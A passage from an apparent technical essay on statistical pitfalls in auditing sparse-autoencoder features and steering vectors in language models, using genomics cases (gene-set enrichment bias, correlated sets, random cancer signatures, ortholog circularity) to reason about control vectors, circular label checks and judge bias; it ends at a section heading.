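Even with the right background, the test assumes that every item was equally likely to enter the list. *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* (Young, Wakefield and colleagues, 2010) showed that RNA sequencing violates this assumption. The method counts fragments of RNA, and a long gene produces more fragments than a short one at the same level of activity. More fragments make a real change easier to detect, so long genes, and the categories made up of them, appear on lists more often.

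To correct for length, they list the genes that changed, fit a curve for how a gene's chance of being listed rises with its length, and then draw random lists in which each gene's chance follows the curve. In data from prostate cancer cells, the correction replaced 8 of the top 25 categories. "Membrane" fell from 16th to 702nd, while "translational elongation", a category of short genes, rose from 92nd to 8th. When they corrected instead for the number of fragments, which also depends on how active the gene is, more than half of the significant categories changed.

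To check whether the corrected list was better, Young and colleagues compared both lists with results from an older technology that has no length bias, using the same liver and kidney samples. The corrected list agreed more closely with those results, but the p-value for the improvement was 0.067, so this part of the evidence is modest. Correcting for fragments is also debatable, since a gene's activity may be part of what the biologist wants to know about.

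For features, the counterpart of gene length is activation frequency. When an auditor encodes both sets of texts and subtracts, a feature that is active on a tenth of all tokens can easily have a large average difference between them. A feature that is active on one token in ten thousand rarely will, because nearly all the values in its average are zero. Suppose the 120 safety features in the example are active more often than the rest, and that this doubles each one's chance of selection. The expected number among fifty is then roughly

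$$50 \times \frac{2 \times 120}{2 \times 120 + 1{,}880} \approx 5.7$$

and a count of five is slightly below average. An auditor could estimate the weights by repeatedly splitting the texts at random and recording how often features of each frequency reach the top fifty. The next step would be to draw weighted random lists, as Young and colleagues did with genes.

### Near-duplicate features

The test also treats every feature as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 160 safety features are really 32 groups of five near-copies, and each group enters the list together or not at all. Five safety labels from one group would then be a single finding, and the chance of seeing five would be about 9%, not 0.012%, even with the whole dictionary as the baseline.

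Real features overlap less neatly, and genomics has a formula for the general case. It applies to tests that compare a category's average score with everyone else's. If the $m$ members of the category have an average correlation of $r$ with each other, the variance of their average is larger than for independent members by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

For 50 features with an average correlation of 0.05, the variance inflation factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 50 features are equivalent to 50 / 3.45 = 14.5 independent ones. A test that assumes independence, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, will actually have a rate of about 29%. The factor grows with the size of the category, so a weaker correlation produces the same false-alarm rate in a larger category.

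In *Camera*, Wu and Smyth (2012) built a test that corrects for this factor. They simulated a category of 100 genes with a correlation of 0.05 and no real effect, and ran four existing tests with a nominal error rate of 5%. Those tests had false positive rates of 37% to 42%, compared with the 42% predicted by the formula. The corrected test had a rate just under 5%.

Such correlations are also common in real data. In breast tumours, 96% of the categories that Wu and Smyth examined had a positive average correlation. The correlations were weaker but still present in cells from genetically identical mice. In an extreme case from *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, 1,538 transcripts with an estimated correlation of 0.185 had a variance factor of 285, so they carried about as much information as 5.4 independent transcripts. The paper cautions that one of its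 estimates may be too high because of limited data.

An auditor can get a first estimate of $r$ from the dictionary. If all decoder vectors have length one and the auditor scores features by their dot product with a random direction, the correlation between two features' scores is the cosine between their decoder vectors. The average cosine among the safety features is therefore the $r$ in the formula, at least for a random vector. Real steering vectors are not random, and the scores of features that tend to be active on the same texts may be correlated even if their decoder vectors are at right angles.

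The list-based test is more reliable at low correlations. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, simulated it on categories of 100 genes with no real effects. At a nominal rate of 5%, its false alarm rate was 3.8% with a correlation of 0.2 and 12% with a correlation of 0.5. The problem was much worse for small p-values. At a correlation of 0.5, results that should occur once in a thousand tests occurred about once in twenty. Their lists included genes that changed in either direction, which reduces the effect of weak correlations. An auditor who lists only positive coefficients would lose some of that protection.

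Correcting for correlation can also hide true results. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* reports that *Camera* removed a known false result in all seven datasets but missed the true result in two of them. The standard software now sets the correlation to 0.01 unless the user asks for an estimate, according to *RNA-seq analysis is easy as 1-2-3 with limma, Glimma and edgeR*. For 50 features, that gives a factor of only 1.49, so an auditor who used this default could still be overconfident.

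### Vague labels and features with several meanings

Before running any of these tests, someone has to decide which labels count as safety-related. Gene databases have fixed categories, but even some of those are too broad to be informative. Fontanillo, Nogales-Cadenas and colleagues (2011), in *Functional Analysis beyond Enrichment*, point out that "regulation of biological process" covers more than 44% of the human genes with an annotation for a biological process. Some categories are also near-synonyms, such as "cell cycle" and "cell cycle process". If both are enriched, the results table appears to show two separate discoveries.

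The category can be broad as long as the same rule decides which labels count in both the list and the background. With free-text labels, it is easy to apply different rules by mistake. An auditor might read the fifty labels by hand and count *warnings about medication* as safety-related, but use a keyword search to count safety labels among the other features. If the search finds 120 and a careful reader would have found 240, the auditor would expect three in the list by chance when the correct number is six. A single language model could instead classify all the labels without being told which ones are in the list. It would still make mistakes, but they would affect both counts.

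The test can also mislead if the auditor chooses the category after seeing the labels. If an auditor tests 100 unrelated kinds of label on a vector with nothing unusual in it, about five will have p-values below 0.05. An auditor who notices five safety labels and then decides to test for safety has in effect tried many categories, with no record of how many.

Genes with several functions cause a different difficulty, because a heavily annotated gene adds one to the count for each of its GO terms whenever it enters a list. *GeneWalk identifies relevant gene functions for a biological context* (Ietswaart, Gyori and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of *EGFR*, which affects cell division, survival and movement, among other things, though an experiment may involve only one of these. In the paper's data on mice that lacked a gene needed to insulate nerve fibres, a standard test found "protein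 binding" enriched. That annotation was true of the gene *Mal*, but *Mal* mattered in this experiment because of its role in the insulation. Its more specific annotation, "structural constituent of myelin sheath", was not enriched.

Features can also have several meanings. The dense features that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied seemed to change meaning from one text to another. If a feature is active on both threats and chess commentary, and its label mentions the threats, the test will count it as a safety feature even when the vector contains it because of the chess. Correcting the p-value can't fix this, because the error is in what the auditor counted.

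### What question the test answers

Goeman and Bühlmann distinguish two null hypotheses. The competitive null is that genes in the category changed no more often than other genes. The self-contained null is that no gene in the category changed. The tests above all use the competitive null, so they can show whether a vector is unusually rich in safety features, but not whether it contains any.

An absence claim is about the second question. In the right-hand column of the example, a p-value of 0.18 means that five safety labels is not an unusual number for features active on such prompts. If the labels are correct, the vector still contains five safety-related components, and one of them might be the reason a model starts lying. Competitive tests can also mislead when the rest of the vector changes. Adding forty features about cookery to a vector would push some safety features out of the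 top fifty. The safety result would become less significant even though the vector contained as much of each safety feature as before.

Self-contained tests have the opposite weakness, because they give significant results too easily. In one comparison that Mubeen and colleagues summarise, every random set of more than 50 genes was significant under two such methods. A steering vector will rarely be at an exact right angle to every safety feature, so the strict version of the null hypothesis is almost certainly false before anyone tests it. The auditor would have to decide how large a component matters and test against that size, and so far labels are little help in choosing it.

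Goeman and Bühlmann also distinguish tests by what would vary if someone repeated the study. In the urn model, a repetition draws new genes and keeps the same patients, whereas a real repetition would measure the same genes in new patients. They mention a method whose inventors said it could give statistically meaningful results without experimental replication. This is true under the urn model, but the result would apply only to the samples already measured.

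An auditor who draws features from an urn makes the same substitution, because repeating the audit would mean collecting new honest and dishonest texts, building another vector and decomposing it with the same dictionary. Goeman and Bühlmann recommend shuffling the patients' group labels instead of the genes. The auditor can likewise shuffle which texts count as honest, rebuild the vector, and count the safety features in its top fifty. After a thousand shuffles, the auditor knows how many safety labels these texts produce when the grouping is unrelated to honesty. Shuffling also accounts for near-duplicates and activation frequency, since the shuffled vectors are built from the same texts and decomposed with the same dictionary.

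However, the number of texts limits the number of possible shuffles. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* says that this kind of test performs poorly with about seven or fewer samples per group. If a steering vector is made from a single pair of prompts, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.5.

### Random signatures that predict cancer outcomes

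Biologists use enrichment tests to check what a list of genes contains. They also test whether a list predicts an outcome, and in those tests the usual idea of chance can be badly wrong. For example, cancer researchers often derive a "signature", a set of genes that responds to some mechanism in the laboratory, and check whether it predicts how long patients survive. If it does, they take this as evidence that the mechanism matters in human cancer.

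Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested gene signatures that should have nothing to do with cancer. One came from the blood of people who had laughed after a meal, and another from the brains of mice that had lost fights. Both predicted survival in a group of 295 breast cancer patients. Venet and colleagues then compared each of 47 published cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Of the 47, 28 were not significantly better than random and 11 did worse than the typical random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival by the usual test.

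The explanation is that faster growth both makes tumours more dangerous and changes the activity of many genes. More than half of the genes Venet and colleagues measured had activity correlated with how fast cells were dividing, so nearly any large set of genes reflects growth to some degree. When they adjusted for growth, the published and random signatures both lost most of their predictive power. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature did not have this effect, because the remaining genes still reflected growth.

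Researchers with a competing signature argued in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* that the three unrelated signatures had only weak effects, and that a real signature should predict in a specified direction and work in several groups of patients. These are good standards, but they don't overturn the main finding, which rests on thousands of random sets, not just three examples, and held in a second group of patients. In that group, the share of published signatures that beat the best 5% of random ones was even lower (about 30%, against 40% in the first).

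*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports that, with an empirical p-value, published signatures do better than random ones and most random ones are not significant. The second result is close to guaranteed, because an empirical p-value compares a signature with random ones, and only about 5% of random signatures can rank in the top 5%. The paper therefore mostly supports the remedy that Venet and colleagues proposed, which is to test whether a signature does better than random ones, rather than whether it has any association at all.

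Steering may also have a shared cause, because a large push in almost any direction could make a model less coherent, and a less coherent model might refuse less often or make more false statements. If so, a vector would change safety-related behaviour whether it had five safety features or none. Deleting cell-division genes failed to remove growth, and a removal test on a steering vector could fail in the same way. Taking out every feature with a safety label may leave much of the same information in features with other labels.

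### Control vectors

A control vector plays the part of the random signature. The auditor steers with many random or unrelated directions, at the same layer and with the same length as the real vector, and measures the same behaviour each time. If $b$ of the $n$ controls have at least as large an effect as the real vector, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{n + 1}$$

The ones in the formula count the real vector as one of the draws. If it were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the $n + 1$ ranks, so its chance of ranking first would be $1/(n+1)$. Wu and Smyth describe p-values from random gene sets in the same way, with the original set included in the count.

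Under this formula, the number of controls determines the smallest possible p-value, however strong the effect is. With ten controls, the number of random features Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the smallest possible p-value for one vector is 1/11, or about 0.09. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 controls, and 0.01 requires at least 99. An auditor who measures 20 behaviours and divides the 0.05 threshold among them needs at least 399.

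With ten controls and a threshold of 0.05, the result for a single vector will be "not significant" even if the vector has ten times the effect of any control. This matters most when the auditor hopes to find nothing, because a non-significant result can support a claim of absence only if the test could have produced a significant one.

Testing several vectors strengthens the evidence, but less so if they share controls. If three vectors each beat their own ten controls, the probability under pure chance is (1/11)³, or about 0.0008. If all three share the same ten controls, the probability rises to 1/286, or about 0.0035, because a weak set of controls would make it easier for all three vectors to win. The auditor could also assume that the effects of controls follow a normal distribution. A vector five standard deviations above the average of ten controls would then have a p-value of about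 0.0005. But this small p-value depends entirely on how often a random direction has an extreme effect, and ten measurements are too few to estimate that well.

The kind of control matters as well as the number of controls. Random directions test whether any vector of the same size would have the same effect, and random features from the dictionary are a stricter control. Vectors from shuffled texts keep the topic and style of the original texts and remove only the contrast. They are short because each is the difference between two nearly equal averages, so the auditor has to scale them up. If a vector beats random directions but not vectors from shuffled texts, its effect may come from the subject matter of the texts.

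### Enrichment tests on SAE features

Recent work on single-cell foundation models combines the two fields. These networks take in the activity of thousands of genes in one cell, much as a language model takes in tokens, and learn to predict values that researchers have hidden. Researchers can train an SAE on the networks' activations. Each feature's strongest activations fall on genes instead of passages of text, so an enrichment test can replace the explainer. If a feature's top genes are enriched for "cell cycle", that term becomes its label, with a p-value.

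*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026) ran this test on 5,120 features from one layer of a model called AIDO.Cell. It found a significant GO term for 64% of the features, compared with about 34% of the layer's raw neurons. The comparison is more informative than the 64% alone. Because the training data were blood cells, an unsuitable background could make many features look enriched for immune functions, but it would do the same for the neurons. A feature also counts as annotated if its only significant term is as vague as "cellular process", so the paper compared the most specific term for each feature, and the SAE again did better than the neurons. Independent component analysis, an older and simpler way to find directions, did almost exactly as well as the SAE, so specific labels are not evidence that an SAE in particular has found the model's own units.

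In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied about 107,000 features from every layer of two other models, Geneformer and scGPT. Kendiukhov used Fisher's exact test to check each feature's top 20 genes against five databases. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of the features had at least one significant annotation.

Kendiukhov also asked whether the features without annotations were just noise. In the four Geneformer layers tested, between 95% and 98.5% of them belonged to a group that included annotated features and whose members tend to be active together. Such high percentages are expected, because a handful of groups covered 96% to 99.5% of all features, so nearly any feature would share a group with an annotated one. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and concludes only that most of the unannotated features are probably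 not random noise.

In more demanding intervention tests, Kendiukhov set each of 50 well-annotated Geneformer features to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For the median feature, the change was 2.36 times as large for genes in the annotated category as for other genes. Some of this difference is expected, because the category came from the genes on which the feature was most active. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, so the change was about the same for both groups of genes, and none of the 50 features reached a ratio of 2. The scGPT test had to use the same activity level for every gene, so it probably understates how specific the model's features are.

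The last test used real cells in which biologists had suppressed a single gene. Kendiukhov fed these cells to Geneformer and looked for features whose activity changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes tested. For 48 of the genes, a database lists the other genes they are known to control. If the features represent this control, the ones that change should be features for those controlled genes. This was true for only 3 of the 48, and a 5% threshold could produce two or three such matches by chance.

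Training the SAE on cells from more tissues raised the number of matches from 3 to 5 of 48, but none of the original three were among the five, which looks more like chance than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. However, the test could have missed some real knowledge, because the database is incomplete and an average of only two or three features responded to each suppressed gene. The test is stronger evidence about the labels. Roughly half of the features in that layer had a statistically significant annotation, but the annotations were almost no help in working out which features would respond when a particular gene was suppressed.

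## When a label is checked against the evidence that produced it

A check is circular if it tests a claim against the evidence used to produce it. Suppose an explainer reads ten passages and labels a feature *legal text*, and an auditor then confirms that the label fits those ten passages. The explainer chose the label because it fits them, so a wrong label would have passed too.

The value of a check depends on a ratio:

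$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{label right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{label wrong})}$$

If a check passes 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, a pass triples the odds that a label is right, from even to three to one. With the ten reused passages, nearly every label passes, right or wrong, so a pass barely changes the odds. Circularity is therefore a matter of degree. It is usually harder to spot than it is here because the shared evidence passes through several intermediate steps, as it did in two long arguments in genomics.

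### The dispute over related genes

When one species splits into two, each inherits a copy of the same gene. Biologists call these copies orthologs, such as the myoglobin genes of humans and mice. When a gene duplicates within a genome, the copies are paralogs, such as human myoglobin and human hemoglobin. The "ortholog conjecture" is that orthologs are more alike in function than paralogs. Databases rely on it when they copy annotations from one species to another.

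Automatic annotations can't test the conjecture, because much of the software that writes them assumes it. *Phylogenetic and Functional Assessment of Orthologs Inference Projects and Methods* excluded them for a similar reason, to avoid what it calls "a serious circular dependency". Nehrt, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals*, used curated annotations instead, mostly experimental ones, from 12,204 papers on human and mouse genes. They scored each pair of genes $p$ and $q$ by the GO terms the two had in common:

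$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|T_p \cap T_q|}{|T_p|} + \frac{|T_p \cap T_q|}{|T_q|}\right)$$

$T_p$ is the set of terms for gene $p$, including the broader terms above each one. For biological processes, orthologs averaged between 0.4 and 0.5, whether their protein sequences were 51% or 99% identical. Paralogs with sequences at least 70% identical scored higher than orthologs. Nehrt and colleagues concluded that the conjecture was wrong for humans and mice, and that a protein's function depends more on the cell around it than on its sequence.

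The researchers had checked for the effect of shared evidence. Gene pairs with annotations from the same paper scored 0.1 to 0.3 higher, but paralogs still scored higher when the researchers used only pairs with annotations from separate papers. They found the same pattern when they compared gene activity in 25 tissues using microarrays, which involve no annotations.

*On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity* (Thomas, Wood and colleagues, 2012) reworks one of Nehrt and colleagues' examples. The human and mouse versions of the gene *MAP4K2* have sequences that are 94% identical, but their functional similarity score was only 5%. The human gene's annotations describe a role in a signalling cascade, while the mouse gene's describe the transport of small packages inside the cell. Apparently nobody had tested the mouse gene for signalling. Thomas and colleagues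 say that the score measures "annotation congruence", meaning agreement between what biologists have demonstrated so far about each gene, and that a gene may have a function its annotations don't list.

Biologists run different experiments on different species. The Gene Ontology had 22,114 annotations about development for mouse genes and 3,197 for human genes, because researchers can breed mutant mice but study many human genes in isolated cells. Two mouse genes will therefore tend to have more similar annotations than a mouse gene and a human gene, regardless of what the genes do.

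Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues (2012), in *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture*, measured several of these biases on 395,328 pairs of genes from 13 species. Even annotations from different papers were more similar if the papers shared an author, and Nehrt and colleagues had not removed this effect. Such links raise the measured similarity of paralogs within a species the most. These paralogs were about 40 times as likely as orthologs to have annotations from the same article.

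Altenhoff and colleagues then excluded every pair with a common author and corrected for how similar random genes from the same species look. This reversed the result. In two species of yeast, one-to-one orthologs had an average corrected similarity of 0.36, against 0.20 for other related genes. Across all 13 species, the orthologs' advantage was modest. Even after the correction, functional similarity had almost no correlation with sequence similarity (−0.023), as Nehrt and colleagues had also found.

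Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, doubted that any correction would be enough. Of 31 human-mouse gene pairs that had identical proteins and appeared together in the same papers, eight had no annotation in common. Some "experimental" annotations were inferred from a related gene, such as one for a human gene that came from an experiment on the monkey version. Inferring an annotation this way assumes that related genes do the same thing, so the annotation can't be used to test whether they do.

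Chen and Zhang found in RNA sequencing data from nine species that orthologs were more similar in activity than paralogs within a species. This contradicts the microarray result, which they attributed to the difficulty of comparing different genes or species with microarrays. *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs* later supported the conjecture, again with evidence that did not depend on annotations. The conjecture seems to hold on average, but so weakly that some of the work in a recent overview, *Perspectives on Orthology During the Quest for Orthologs*, treats equal function as something to test in each case.

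Nehrt and colleagues were careful but still missed a link. An auditor who has removed one kind of shared evidence, such as reused passages, should likewise expect other kinds to remain.

### Two types of circularity in mutation predictors

The second case concerns missense variants, mutations that change a single amino acid in a protein. Many tools predict which variants cause disease, and most of the data for training and testing them comes from a few public databases. In *The Evaluation of Tools Used to Predict the Impact of Missense Variants*, Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015) studied ten tools on five datasets and found two types of circularity.

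In type 1, the same variant appears in both the training and test data, so a tool can score well by memorizing the answer. In type 2, the variants differ but come from the same protein. A tool can still score well because databases often list all of a protein's known variants as harmful, or all of them as harmless. Suppose 95% of the test variants are in such proteins, and the tool was trained on variants from every protein. It can get at least 95% right by repeating each protein's usual label, even if it can't distinguish harmful mutations from harmless ones.

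Grimm and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, a majority vote over the protein's other variants, and it did very well on some datasets. A version of the tool FATHMM also looked excellent on those datasets, partly because it took into account how often related proteins had harmful variants. That version lost its advantage on proteins with a real mix of harmful and harmless variants.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* measured type 1 circularity in seven tools. All of them scored notably higher when the test data could overlap with their training data than on a clean dataset, and their ranking changed. So the problem affects even someone who only wants to pick the best tool.

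Both types have close counterparts in feature labelling. A reused passage is like a reused variant, and two passages from the same article are like two variants in the same protein. If a feature is active throughout one software licence, a label written from the licence's first page will probably do well on the second, even if the label is wrong about licences in general.

### Testing on evidence that arrives later

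One remedy is to make predictions first and then wait for the evidence. In the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) challenges, research groups predict the functions of proteins that biologists have not fully studied. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* describes the second round, in which the organisers released 100,816 protein sequences and closed submissions in January 2014. They waited until that September and then scored the predictions on proteins that had gained experimental annotations since the deadline. No method could have copied those annotations from the database, because they were added after submissions closed.

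For the fourth round, the organisers waited five years and compared 148 methods. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictions have clearly improved since the second round. The methods did worse on proteins that already had some experimental annotations and later gained more of the same kind. An auditor faces a similar task when a feature already has a plausible label and they want to know what else it responds to.

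Later evidence isn't necessarily independent of the tools it is used to test. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* tested tools that predict the effects of mutations on variants that a clinical database released after the tools' training data. But laboratories may consult the same tools when they classify new variants. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* warns that this could inflate the tools' scores, especially because recent clinical recommendations give some predictions more weight than before.

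This kind of test is easy to run with features, because an auditor can write down a label and what it predicts before collecting new passages or steering the model. The person who collects the passages should not see the label, because it may influence which ones they choose.

### The charge that feature evidence is circular

*Case Study*, an online critique of SAE features, judges them by standards from several sciences. It treats a label such as *deception* as a construct, which nobody can observe directly and which must be supported by several different predictions. A *deception* feature should be inactive on sarcasm and fiction. Steering with it should produce deceptive text, and a similar feature should appear when researchers retrain the dictionary. Agreement between different methods is called convergent validity, and separation from neighbouring concepts discriminant validity.

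The critique finds both lacking for most features. It calls the usual evidence, the passages that activate a feature most strongly, circular because the label was derived from those same passages. Its deeper objection is that a sparse autoencoder creates the features it measures, so even a well-confirmed label might describe the autoencoder's dictionary rather than the model.

Parts of this critique are too strong. Tan and colleagues used hard negatives to test features on neighbouring concepts, a kind of test that is supposedly rare, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 dictionaries. Because a label can fail on new passages, scoring it on them is also not circular in the way that scoring it on the original passages is. The objection about the dictionary is harder to answer, because testing more passages cannot settle it. Settling it requires changing something inside the model or finding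 the same concept by another method.

### New passages, and labels that share a source

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids both of Grimm and colleagues' types of circularity. Its explainers read passages from one set of articles, and its judges test the labels on a separate set, with about 500,000 tokens in each. The judges see random passages on which the feature is inactive, plus up to 50 on which it is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder vector is active. These additional passages serve the same purpose as the proteins with mixed variants, because recognising the general topic is no longer enough to tell whether the feature is active.

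Like Puri and colleagues' clarity score, *SAGE* (2025) tests a label on new sentences that a language model writes to match it. A sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature more than half as strongly as the highest activation in the original top ten passages. This test would expose a label that is too broad, such as *legal text* for a feature that is active only on indemnity clauses.

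People can also judge labels. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a label and two similar texts, then picked the text more likely to activate the feature. On average, they were right on 43.67 of 50 features with the paper's own labels and 31.67 with labels from activation oracles. Guessing would average 25.

Testing a label on fresh passages still misses some errors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses artificial features, so the program that generates them determines which label is correct, without a judge. Each feature activates strongly on one kind of scene, moderately on a second and not at all on a third. The paper pairs each correct label with a false one that swaps the strong and moderate scenes. Both labels imply that the feature is active on the same scenes, so a yes-or-no test of activity can't distinguish them, however independent its evidence is.

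Comparing a label with someone else's is a weaker check than it seems, because two explainers who read much the same passages will often agree and will miss the same things. Tatsat and Shater cross-checked their labels against the descriptions on Neuronpedia, which they sensibly did not treat as the truth, but they could also take their activating passages from Neuronpedia.

### Features chosen because they match the vector

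Suppose an auditor decomposes an honesty vector, finds a feature labelled *honesty* near the top, and cites this as evidence that the vector is about honesty. The auditor then steers with the feature, and the model becomes more honest. This result is weak evidence for the label, because the auditor selected the feature for pointing in roughly the same direction as the vector. Steering with it adds some of the vector, so it would probably have a similar effect whatever its label.

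The feature could even be spurious, like the one in Mayne and colleagues' corrigibility example, and still steer the model much as the vector does. The auditor would need evidence that wasn't used to select the feature. One way to get it is to split the honest and dishonest texts in half, choose features using the first half, and predict from their labels which passages in the second half will activate them. Any bias that both halves share would remain, so a second set of texts from another source would be better.

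Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, separated selection from testing, although they started from topics rather than a steering vector. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to features that were active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others, then tested the label by steering the model on unrelated instructions. They tuned the method's settings on one layer and seven forums, and held out another layer and the other four forums.

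The separation was not complete, because Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by a score meant to predict how well each would steer. When they dropped this filter, performance fell only modestly. They were surprised that labels chosen from activity alone therefore still gave some information about the effect of steering.

### Judges that have seen the label

A judge told that a text comes from a model steered towards formality may find formality in an ordinary business letter. It is safer to let the judge name the change on its own. *Many Are My Names* gives a judge 72 steered and 36 unsteered texts for each feature, with no label, and asks for the most coherent difference. The researchers assign a label only afterwards and compare the judge's work with human annotations.

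A feature is kept only if the judge marks the effect in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more groups of prompts. The judge writes the description after reading those same texts and then counts how many fit it, so the count is partly circular. A second judge could apply the description to new texts without knowing which were steered.

Sometimes a judge has to see the label, because the question is whether the text contains that particular concept. In Jørgensen and Hansen's study, GPT-4o rated how well each text included its target. It sometimes gave zero to texts that were close to the label or matched it, so seeing a label doesn't always make a judge generous. None of these studies compares the same judge with and without the label, so the size of the label's effect is unknown. An auditor could estimate it by attaching wrong labels to some texts and counting how often the judge accepts them.

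### One model family in every role

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write labels and to score them. When scoring, GPT-4 may give higher scores to labels written in the style of its own model family, or it may read an ambiguous label the same way the writer did when nobody else would.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025), which tested models that are now old, found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 both judged explanations of circuits, which are groups of model components that carry out a task together. The GPT judge scored Gemini's explanations 0.12 higher than GPT's on both description quality and task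 accuracy. The Gemini judge scored them 0.09 higher on description quality and 0.23 higher on task accuracy. The larger gap on task accuracy may reflect some favouritism, but both judges still scored Gemini's explanations higher.

This design works because each judge rates both families. With the Gemini judge alone, a lead of 0.23 could have come from either better explanations or a biased judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also has every judge rate every writer's answers, and it records the probability each judge assigns to each answer to test whether judges simply rate familiar text higher.

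*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same approach for feature labels on a small scale. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels, and each tests the other's. A label that depends on an interpretation only its writer would make should then do worse. But both models learned from large amounts of similar text, so they may still make the same mistakes.

### The same stereotype on both sides

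Suppose a language model writes the contrast texts for a sycophancy vector from the word "sycophancy". It might produce answers that open with "What a brilliant question!", and the vector then contains effusive praise. A feature that is active on effusive praise ranks high in the decomposition, and an explainer labels it *sycophancy* because language models associate sycophancy with such praise. The audit therefore finds that the vector contains what its makers intended, though nobody has checked whether the vector affects a model that calmly agrees with a user's wrong arithmetic.

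The steps in this audit are all consistent with one another, and using several model families wouldn't help if they all label the same text as sycophantic. The auditor needs text that somebody produced for another purpose. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags meet this condition because people wrote them to file questions, not to describe a neural network. But the tags can be incomplete. Someone who mentions Europe in a post about applying for a PhD may not tag it "Europe", so a correct feature can look wrong. Tags are also better suited to topics like baseball than to concepts like honesty.

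An easier check is to change how the concept appears in the prompt. *Many Are My Names* tested features linked to storytelling by first rewording the request for a story, then replacing the request with the opening of a story for the model to continue. About 60% of the features found only in the storytelling condition still appeared when the request was reworded, but not when it was replaced with a story opening. An explainer might well have labelled these features *storytelling*, though they seem to be involved only in starting a story.

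### Why agreement can still count

A label can be correct even if it was checked against the same evidence that produced it. The label *Golden Gate Bridge* came from passages about the bridge, and it is a good label. A circular check doesn't change how likely a label is to be correct, so an auditor who discovers one should discount the check without rejecting the label.

Two checks can provide more evidence than one even if they aren't completely independent. Suppose each check passes 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, and a label is equally likely to be right or wrong before any check. Passing the first check multiplies the odds that the label is right by 3, which raises the probability to 75%. If the second check always gives the same verdict as the first, the probability stays at 75%. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, passing both multiplies the odds by 9, and the probability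 rises to 90%. In an intermediate case, the second check passes 90% of the right labels that passed the first and 60% of the wrong ones. Passing it then multiplies the odds by only another 1.5, which brings the probability to 82%.

The most useful second check is therefore one that fails for different reasons, even if it is less accurate. Passages that activate the feature can mislead because they come from an unrepresentative collection of text, and steering can mislead because strong steering disrupts the model. There is little reason to expect both to suggest the same wrong concept, as long as nobody chose the feature for its effect on steering and the judge didn't know the label.

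## Whether a label predicts what steering does

A label can pass every check on new passages and still mislead someone about steering, because those checks show when a feature is active, not what happens when somebody turns it up. The evidence on how well one predicts the other is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

### The model's reaction to a concept

There is some reason to expect a feature's label to predict what steering does. An SAE adds a feature's decoder vector to its reconstruction whenever the feature is active, so adding that vector to the residual stream should make the model process a text roughly as if the feature's usual trigger were present. The label describes the trigger, while the effect of steering is the model's reaction to it. These nearly coincide for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because a model that has just read about the bridge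 tends to keep writing about it. But steering with a feature labelled *threats* could have the opposite effect to the one its label suggests, since a chat model might become more cautious when it reacts as if it had received a threat.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, describe a feature that is strongly active on the word "primary". Turning it up did not steer the model meaningfully, and at high strength the model just repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A label naming the word would be accurate, but few people would predict that output from it. Arad and colleagues call this feature an input feature, as opposed to an output feature, which has a clear effect on what the model writes. Their example of an output feature produced coherent text at the right strength. Features with high output scores and low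 input scores steered better than those with the reverse.

Steering also has to pass through the rest of the model. If $F$ stands for all the later layers, adding $\alpha$ units of a decoder vector $d$ to an activation $h$ changes the output by

$$F(h + \alpha d) - F(h)$$

If $F$ were linear, this would equal $\alpha F(d)$, so the change would be the same for every text and would double whenever $\alpha$ doubled. Real layers are not linear. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs nothing until its input exceeds 3, and then outputs the excess. Before steering, its input is 2.5 on one text and 1 on another. Steering that adds 1 to the input produces an output of 0.5 on the first text and nothing on the second. Adding 4 instead produces 3.5 on the first and 2 on the second. Quadrupling the strength multiplied the effect by seven on one text and created an effect on the other, though the feature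 and its label stayed the same.

### The feature that changed the wrong bias

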